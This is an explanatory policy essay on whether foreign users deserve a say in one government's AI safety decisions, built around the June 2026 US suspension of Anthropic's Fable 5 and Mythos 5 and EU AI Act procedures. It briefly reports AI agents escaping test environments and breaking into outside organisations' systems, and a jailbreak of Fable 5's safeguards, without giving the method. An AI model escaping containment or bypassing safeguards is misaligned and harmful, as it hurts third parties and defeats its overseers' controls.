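# Who Gets a Say When One Country's Safety Decision About an AI Model Affects Users Worldwide

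## How one government's decision about an AI model reaches users in other countries

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. These models write software, answer medical and legal questions and find security flaws in computer systems, and people use them in almost every country. But each company answers first to its home government, the one with legal authority over it. That government can make a safety decision, an official act that allows, delays, suspends or sets conditions on a model because of the harm it might do.

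A government's safety decision about an AI model usually affects people in other countries. A hospital in Portugal or a software firm in Kenya may lose a tool, or face a new danger, because of a decision that neither it nor its government took part in. Either would then be an affected party, meaning a person, firm or government whose interests a decision materially changes, through lost access or exposure to risk. Whether affected parties abroad should have some say became a practical question in June 2026, when the US government restricted new models from two American companies.

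### Hosted and open-weight models

How far a decision reaches depends first on where the model runs. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a request through an app, or from another program through an application programming interface (API), and the servers compute an answer and send it back. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the weights of frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic never leave US territory. People in other countries can therefore use these models without having a copy of the weights.

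Because a hosted model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can withdraw it everywhere at once. Products from other companies that rely on the model also fail, so some people lose a service without having heard of the model's provider. A provider can also cut off selected customers, but only if it knows who they are. It usually knows an account's billing address but is much less likely to know the user's nationality.

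An open-weight model works differently, because anyone may download its files and run them. If a government orders the developer to stop distributing one, the developer and public model libraries can delete the files from their sites, but copies already downloaded will keep working. Reddie notes that global distribution is practically impossible to contain after publication, and that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export controls, which require a government licence to send goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. For these models, the decision that matters most is therefore the one made before publication.

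### Who makes the decision

Developers often choose to hold models back. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel's paper for the London defence institute RUSI, traces this practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared that people would use the technology for disinformation. OpenAI made that decision itself, but a developer's home government can also give it orders, and such an order can affect every user of a hosted model.

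A regulator that controls entry to a market affects users in other countries less directly. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, can decide whether and on what terms an American company may offer a model in the EU, but it cannot close that company's service in Brazil. It still has leverage because few companies would give up the European market lightly.

In practice, the decisions of governments and companies are hard to separate. A company may do something other than what a government asked, or more than it asked. In June 2026, OpenAI described its own restraint as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), while Anthropic disputed an order and then had to obey it. Hurel doubts that "voluntary" means much here, because a government that can order something is seldom just asking for it. This makes it harder for affected parties abroad to object. A ministry, for example, may not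 know whether to write to the company or the government.

### Suspension, staged release and government preview

The most direct route is a suspension, an order that cuts off access to a model already in use, either temporarily or until the provider meets conditions. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both models down for every customer. A suspension gives users less time to adapt than any other measure, and they may already have arranged their work around the model.

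Governments can also act before a model reaches the public. On 25 June 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration would approve customers case by case, using criteria that remained unclear. The reported aim was to let US intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals and hostile governments obtained the technology.

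OpenAI agreed, and opened a limited preview the next day. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had told the government which "trusted partners" (countries or organisations that may use a model withheld from others) were taking part. It also objected to making the arrangement a long-term default, saying that this keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, people who defend computer networks, and "global partners who need them". Twelve days after the preview began, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, had tested the model, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

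The harm to users abroad was probably modest this time. Most Americans had to wait as well, and earlier models stayed available. At the start of July, a European Commission spokesperson told Axios that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work (*Trump puts allies on notice*). Still, even two weeks in which only selected organisations can use a new model to search for flaws may matter a good deal to people who defend networks. The more lasting problem is that one company and one government settled the list of organisations between them, with no known criteria under which a foreign hospital or bank could apply.

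Meanwhile, the US government was building a regular procedure. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to define the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other American officials.

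The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework around the threshold. A developer first asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. A foreign government therefore sees a covered model after the US government does, and before everyone else only if it or one of its organisations is on the partner list.

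The White House order gives other governments no role. It directs agencies to widen access to covered models, naming rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of recipients. Under its terms, the section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence, and the order as a whole creates no right that anyone, American or foreign, could enforce against the United States. People abroad may still benefit from the clearinghouse it sets up for government and industry to find software flaws and distribute repairs, because a repair to widely used software protects its users in any country.

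The scheme is voluntary. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, reports that the administration considered mandatory checks but dropped them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, but Trump rejected it for fear of stifling innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York. The Brennan Center adds that if the current 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree about a flaw, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, though it would risk legal and financial retaliation. As a result, people abroad may have to wait for a safe model because of informal pressure on its developer, or may get one that testers still had doubts about when the deadline passed.

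Hurel objects mainly to the secrecy of a classified threshold, applied before release and ahead of every other country, on criteria that outsiders cannot see. She does not think it illegitimate for a government to examine a model, and she points out that the EU has given itself powers to do so in a published law. Some secrecy is useful because a detailed test of hacking ability can itself teach hacking. It is less clear why the rules for choosing trusted partners should be obscure too.

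### Conditions set by a large market

A government with no leading AI developer in its territory can still change a model if enough of the model's customers live there. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets rules for general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the Union. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

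When the European Commission asks a provider to reduce a risk, the change can affect users outside Europe. Suppose the Commission's evaluators find that a model gives too much help to people who attack power grids, and the Commission asks for a stronger filter. The provider may install the filter only for European customers, but one version costs less to build and test than two. If the provider settles on one version, users in Canada and India get the European filter too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the Brussels effect. Those users get the filter's inconvenience as well as its protection. OpenAI, for example, runs automatic classifiers while GPT-5.6 writes. When they flag a risky answer, the system may pause it while a larger model reviews the conversation, and OpenAI warns that such checks will sometimes block legitimate work.

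Nobody can yet tell how often this will happen with frontier models, because the Commission's powers were four months old in December 2026. OpenAI already varies its safeguards by model and is working on access that depends on the customer and the task, which would make a separate European version easier to run.

When the Commission asks for withdrawal, European users lose the model because of their own regulator, and the affected parties abroad are the developer and the firms that build on its model. A Turkish company that sells translation software in Germany, for example, would have to find another supplier if the model it uses left the EU market. While the Commission was drafting its procedural rules, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, warned that measures against one model could affect a broad range of downstream applications and might be technically unworkable for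 open-source models. Fines add to the pressure on developers. PPC Land, a trade publication, gives the maximum as 3% of a provider's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so sales outside Europe can raise the maximum.

Unlike the American procedure, the EU procedure gives the provider a right to answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence, and may ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission shows unredacted documents only to outside lawyers and experts engaged by the provider, who must keep them confidential. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings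 Implementing Act*.

Those 21 days apply to cases about fines. For other measures, such as a withdrawal, a provider has to rely on an older law, the EU's market surveillance regulation. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends the rights in Article 18 of that regulation, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), to providers of general-purpose models. An authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and explain what remedies exist. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before deciding, unless the matter is too urgent.

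Companies have less protection in urgent cases. Even before it opens a case, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and, on a first look, an infringement. CCIA Europe objected to the draft of this power, arguing that it gave providers no right to be heard and that the Act allowed such measures only against AI systems, the finished products, and not against the models inside them. The final text keeps the power and adds no hearing. The first objection probably matters less than it appears, because Article 18 itself allows an exception to the hearing in an emergency. The second concerns whether the Commission has the power at all, and a court may have to decide that.

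Almost all these rights belong to the provider. A firm that builds on someone else's model and has complained about it may give its views before the Commission closes the resulting case without a decision on a fine. The regulation gives no comparable right to ordinary users, European or foreign, or to other governments. The Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts, which advises on the Act, includes people from the United States, Canada, China and Egypt, but they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent any country.

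### When a government lets a model run

People abroad can also be harmed when a government decides not to intervene on a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using computer tools, had escaped test environments and broken into the systems of outside organisations. The June executive order had not required companies to hold a licence before developing such models. The home government had in effect left containment to the developers, and when it failed, organisations that had no part in the tests were harmed.

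Both companies told the Commission about the incidents privately before the news became public, an EU official said in a Reuters report of 31 July carried by Euronext. In August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office had found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office wanted to know how the two companies contain and test their models.

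By 6 December the Commission had questioned the companies and received replies, but had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission told Bloomberg it was still assessing the replies, though people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. The Commission's legal footing is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers who spoke in October thought the exemption covered such tests, but Bloomberg's sources described the view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

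The EU could ask these questions because the companies want to sell there. A country with a small market has much less to bargain with, even if an escaped agent does just as much damage there. The EU also asked its questions after the event, and nothing in the Act gave it a say in whether the tests should go ahead.

Misuse by customers raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Brennan Center says attackers could use a model that finds software flaws to freeze payment networks, shut down hospitals and take telecommunications offline. Hurel cites Anthropic's account of a case in late 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A government that lets such a model stay on sale is weighing risks to people it does not represent.

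Permission to release an open-weight model is also permanent. Once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, neither the government that allowed it nor any other can undo the release. By contrast, a government that suspends a hosted model by mistake can restore it within days, which largely ends the harm to users abroad. If the case for hearing outsiders grows with how much they could permanently lose, it is strongest for decisions to allow open-weight releases. Yet these decisions are the least likely to provoke a protest in time, because people notice at once when a service stops working but rarely notice the publication of a file that may one day help someone attack them.

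### Authority over people abroad, and effects on them

Some of these measures rest on laws written to apply to people in other countries. US export rules, for example, can require a licence to re-export a controlled item, which means sending it from one foreign country to another. A related doctrine, the "deemed export", treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Reddie considers it unsettled whether that doctrine covers someone who only queries a hosted model. The EU's AI Act instead binds any provider, wherever it is based, that places its model on the European market.

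Other measures are purely domestic but have effects abroad. Executive Order 14409 gives instructions to American agencies. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 placed no duty on anyone outside the United States, but foreign users found the model unavailable.

The difference matters because legal protection tends to depend on whether a government claims authority over someone, not on how much its decision affects them. When the European Commission proposes to fine a company, it tells the company why and gives it a deadline to reply. If a hospital in Lisbon cannot get a model because of an understanding between OpenAI and the White House, no decision is addressed to the hospital, so it has nothing to appeal. Governments have a reason to keep this arrangement, since each wants the final say on its own territory. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Axios during preparations for a technology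 dialogue with Washington that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". American officials could say the same about their export rules.

Affected parties can have a weaker or stronger say in a decision. Advance notice means telling them about the decision before it takes effect, without asking their view. Consultation means giving them the reasons and a chance to respond before the decision is final, though one government still decides. In a shared decision, more than one government decides, by agreement or by vote. The EU's 21-day rule provides consultation, but only for the company under investigation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something broader when he told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process", with similar standards on all sides, "rather than having something that gets imposed". He could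 mean consultation or a shared decision, and Washington would give up much more control in a shared decision.

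## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos models worried officials well before the US government restricted any of them. Anthropic first shared one in April 2026, with only a few firms, because it could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, the firms were to repair their software before criminals found the same flaws. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the programme grew from 12 American technology and finance firms. The administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any link. According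 to a source close to Anthropic, the company quickly cut off a telecommunications customer when the government asked.

Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models.

### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and Mythos 5 has fewer.

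Within two days, researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call with White House officials about an unrelated topic. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

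On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or take the models off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm Eastern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 10 pm the company had switched off both models for every customer.

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. The models were still offline on the evening of 18 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, though some web pages wrongly say they came back that day. Four members of Congress also mentioned the "continued unavailability" in a letter to Lutnick, which Rep. Liccardo's office published that day as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

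Lutnick first eased the controls on Friday 26 June, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered over 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available to the public for three days before the suspension, returned worldwide the next day after an absence of eighteen days.

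### A licence requirement for one company

Export controls are usually published rules that set out in advance which goods need a licence and for which destinations. Lutnick used an exception that lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, privately and in writing, that a transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such "is informed" letters fairly regularly about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually to stop sales to specific customers.

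Lutnick's letter was far broader. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's report of the text, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

He relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce may place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under a separate regulation, BIS may require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Because that regulation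 applies to listed countries, it is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

The order applied inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, a California laboratory that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any entity not incorporated there. Some of Anthropic's own employees met this definition.

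Americans lost the models too because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston was also a foreign person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that logins were only part of the difficulty. Many companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, so a request from an American firm's account might have come from a colleague abroad. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, but a mistake could have led to prosecution, so it is hard to see what partial service the company could safely have offered that evening.

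In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick avoided the problem by granting exemptions by organisation instead of nationality, so the approved organisations did not have to check passports. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he listed these organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees along with Anthropic's own.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

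Lutnick's order rested on the assumption that a person who sends a question to a hosted model and gets an answer has received an export. Many export lawyers doubt this. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review argues that a Fable 5 user receives neither, since the weights, architecture and code stay hidden. BIS itself wrote, in explaining a 2016 rule, that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule probably does apply, however, to an Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights.

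Commerce's past advice supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud-computing industry has relied on these opinions, and all three were still on the bureau's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

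The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which copies some of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If enough answers add up to a copy, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It would be strange for a similar possibility to make every chat with a model a deemed export.

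Under a narrower theory, which Harvard Law Review credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a particular answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the argument over "release", since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers might help build.

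The four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that "is informed" letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

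If using a hosted model counts as an export, the US government can require a licence for any foreign user's access to any American hosted model, and can do so by private letter within hours. If it does not, officials would need a new law, some other legal basis or informal pressure like that they put on OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington, DC, to cancel the order. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and argued that no statute authorised the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks Legion's most consequential argument is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise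 any executive action of great economic or political weight. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

No ruling, dismissal or settlement in the case is publicly known. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, so a judge may find nothing left to cancel. Legion could answer that the department has kept the power to reimpose it. No court is known to have decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

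### What each side says about the hours before the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards separating the public model from Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks denied that such a bypass could be minor, and pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He also denied any link with the Pentagon dispute and said officials wanted to lift the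 restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

According to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, other officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, and that Bessent had told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. An official also told Axios that the government had left other companies alone because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

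Lutnick gave less detail. In his letter he cited laws against diverting civilian technology to an adversary's military intelligence, but he did not explain why these two models posed that risk. In the July hearing, Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

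Anthropic described the same Friday very differently. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that officials had given it 90 minutes to act and had never before said they considered Fable 5 a national security threat. Anthropic said in a statement that evening that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the evidence concerned a narrow bypass. The company said it had reviewed the underlying report and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It called the order a misunderstanding and said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this action did not meet that standard.

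The accounts of how much warning Anthropic received are closer than they sound. Both include a demand on 12 June to fix or withdraw the model, followed by calls with Amodei. Officials count those hours as the warning, while Anthropic complains that it had no warning before them. Anthropic knew about the bypass because Amazon had told it, but it may not have known how seriously officials took it. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. The members of Congress asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concern with Anthropic, and whether it had given the company the facts and a chance to respond.

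They disagree more deeply about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full abilities. Anthropic replied at the end of June that every model it had tested, including much weaker ones of its own, could match the most serious thing Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the rival models, and its results could be checked. Lutnick offered no comparable evidence in his June letter, although officials may have had classified reasons for saying so little.

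A fault in Fable 5's safeguards also does not fully explain the order, because Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 too, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners. Concern about who those partners were would explain the order better. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the bypass. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the South Korean company, the Pentagon feud and the bypass as rival explanations, and in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* he doubts that anyone will ever know which was decisive.

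### Who knew and who was asked

Foreign bodies already had experience with these models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had examined both before release, and Anthropic names it among those who tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before launch. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address that claim. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been using Mythos since the start of June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

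| Party | What it knew or did before the order | Whether US officials asked it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards | Its chief executive briefed Bessent. Politico's source said the government had asked for feedback on the model; Nolan calls this unclear |
| Anthropic | Heard of the problem from Amazon | Officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| National Security Agency | Reportedly pressed for export controls before the launch | It was already urging action |
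| CAISI | Assesses frontier models for the Commerce Department | Kessler pointed to it as the source of such assessments |
| State, Defense and Energy Departments | No role on record | The procedure did not require their sign-off |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested both models before release | No consultation on record |
| ENISA and the European Commission | ENISA had access to Mythos | No consultation on record |
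| Customers in any country | No notice on record | No |

Nothing public suggests that Washington consulted AISI about the order. When a peer asked whether the institute could work closely with its American counterparts, the minister answered that Britain was "in touch with the US Government" and watching the situation. Pressed on the order itself, she said that it was not for her to discuss American export decisions. Her silence proves little by itself, because she might well have avoided the subject in public even if AISI had advised on the order. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption, which is stronger evidence that Washington had not consulted AISI.

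The European Commission seems to have learned of the order when everyone else did. On 14 June a spokesperson said it was assessing the practical consequences, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Euronews (2026) quotes the Commission's spokesperson as saying that the new models help with cyber-defence but raise "serious cybersecurity concerns that need to be addressed". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Bloomberg later in June that she had raised the matter with the Trump administration and Anthropic.

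Britain had helped to test the models and the EU had begun to use one for its own defence, yet neither is known to have been consulted about the order or even told of it in advance. The Americans who knew most were in much the same position as the public. Even Anthropic had only an afternoon's notice, though what more warning would have changed is a separate question.

### Effects on users abroad

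Users abroad certainly lost access. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which shows how widely it was available but not how many people had come to depend on it in three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, which already handled the requests that Fable 5 declined. A firm in Milan could switch to Opus 4.8 and continue most of its work. Greenberg Traurig cautions that switching may require new checks on data handling and on promises made to customers, which takes longer in a bank than in a design studio.

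ENISA is one of the few named organisations to which a specific loss can be tied. The agency was the first EU body to receive Mythos, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the order cut it off along with the rest of Europe. It is not known how many flaws ENISA would have found with Mythos in those weeks.

Legion's employees in Canada also lost Fable 5. According to TechSpot, the company says each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. As a litigant, Legion has good reason to stress the harm, and no court is known to have tested its claim.

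Beyond these cases, the record is mostly statements. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Losing access would matter greatly if a hospital relied on it for anything urgent, but Nolan's report of his remarks names no hospital and describes no harm to a patient. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it, one of many remarks that fed calls for domestic models. Writers at CEPA argue that the order hurt the people who defend networks. This is plausible, since Glasswing's purpose was to find and repair flaws, but there is no known count of the attacks that succeeded or the repairs that came late because the models were off. There is also no known estimate of the attacks that the suspension may have prevented,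 which would be a benefit abroad as much as at home.

For at least four days in June 2026, an approved American utility could search its software with Mythos 5 while a Dutch utility could not. The approved American organisations could regain access from 26 June, and their foreign employees could use the model too. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

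To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which remained in use after the suspension and blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. This affects programmers worldwide, although Anthropic settled the classifier's strictness in talks with only one government.

### The terms on which the models came back

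Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter that Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed in return to proactively look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed version. It promised designated US agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the agencies quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of such findings. The draft scale is based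 on how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic would presumably have scored the June finding low on added ability, given its tests of weaker models. If officials and the company had shared such a scale on 12 June, it might at least have helped them identify where they disagreed.

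Anthropic made these commitments to the US government. It hopes they will become the start of a template for global coordination, but it did not promise early access or prompt reports to any other government, and it did not mention AISI in them.

The government also kept the power to reimpose restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he could change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. On 30 June, he wrote that he could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He did not define the circumstances, at least in the passages that journalists have quoted, so a foreign customer has little basis for judging how likely another suspension is. Other developers face the same threat. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next developer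 come forward voluntarily, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

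## Whether being affected by a decision gives a right to be heard

Users outside the United States lost Fable 5 through a decision in which they had no part, and many people would call that unfair whatever they thought of the decision itself. Political philosophers have argued about this kind of complaint for decades, mostly over immigration, trade and pollution. Applied to AI models, the argument behind it runs as follows:

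1. If a decision affects a person's important interests, that person has a claim to a say in it.
2. Some national safety decisions about AI models affect the important interests of people in other countries.
3. Those people therefore have a claim to a say in those decisions.

In this argument, a claim is a moral reason that a government ought to answer. Stronger reasons may outweigh it, and it need not match any legal right. "A say" could mean anything from a vote to a letter that an official must read, and much of the disagreement is about which kind of say people are owed.

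The premise about effects abroad is easier to defend than the general principle, but the June suspension is a weaker example than it looks. Most users lost only some convenience, although ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost a tool for defending networks. The summer's break-ins by escaped AI agents are better evidence because their victims had no part in the tests. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to show whom a particular decision affects and what they could lose or gain.

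### Who counts as affected

The idea that being affected by a decision gives a right to be heard is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the principle to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed problems with it, such as that a city might need one electorate for schools and another for zoning, or that people who pay more tax might deserve more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his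 people should take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them, and Dahl wondered whether there was some wisdom in this.

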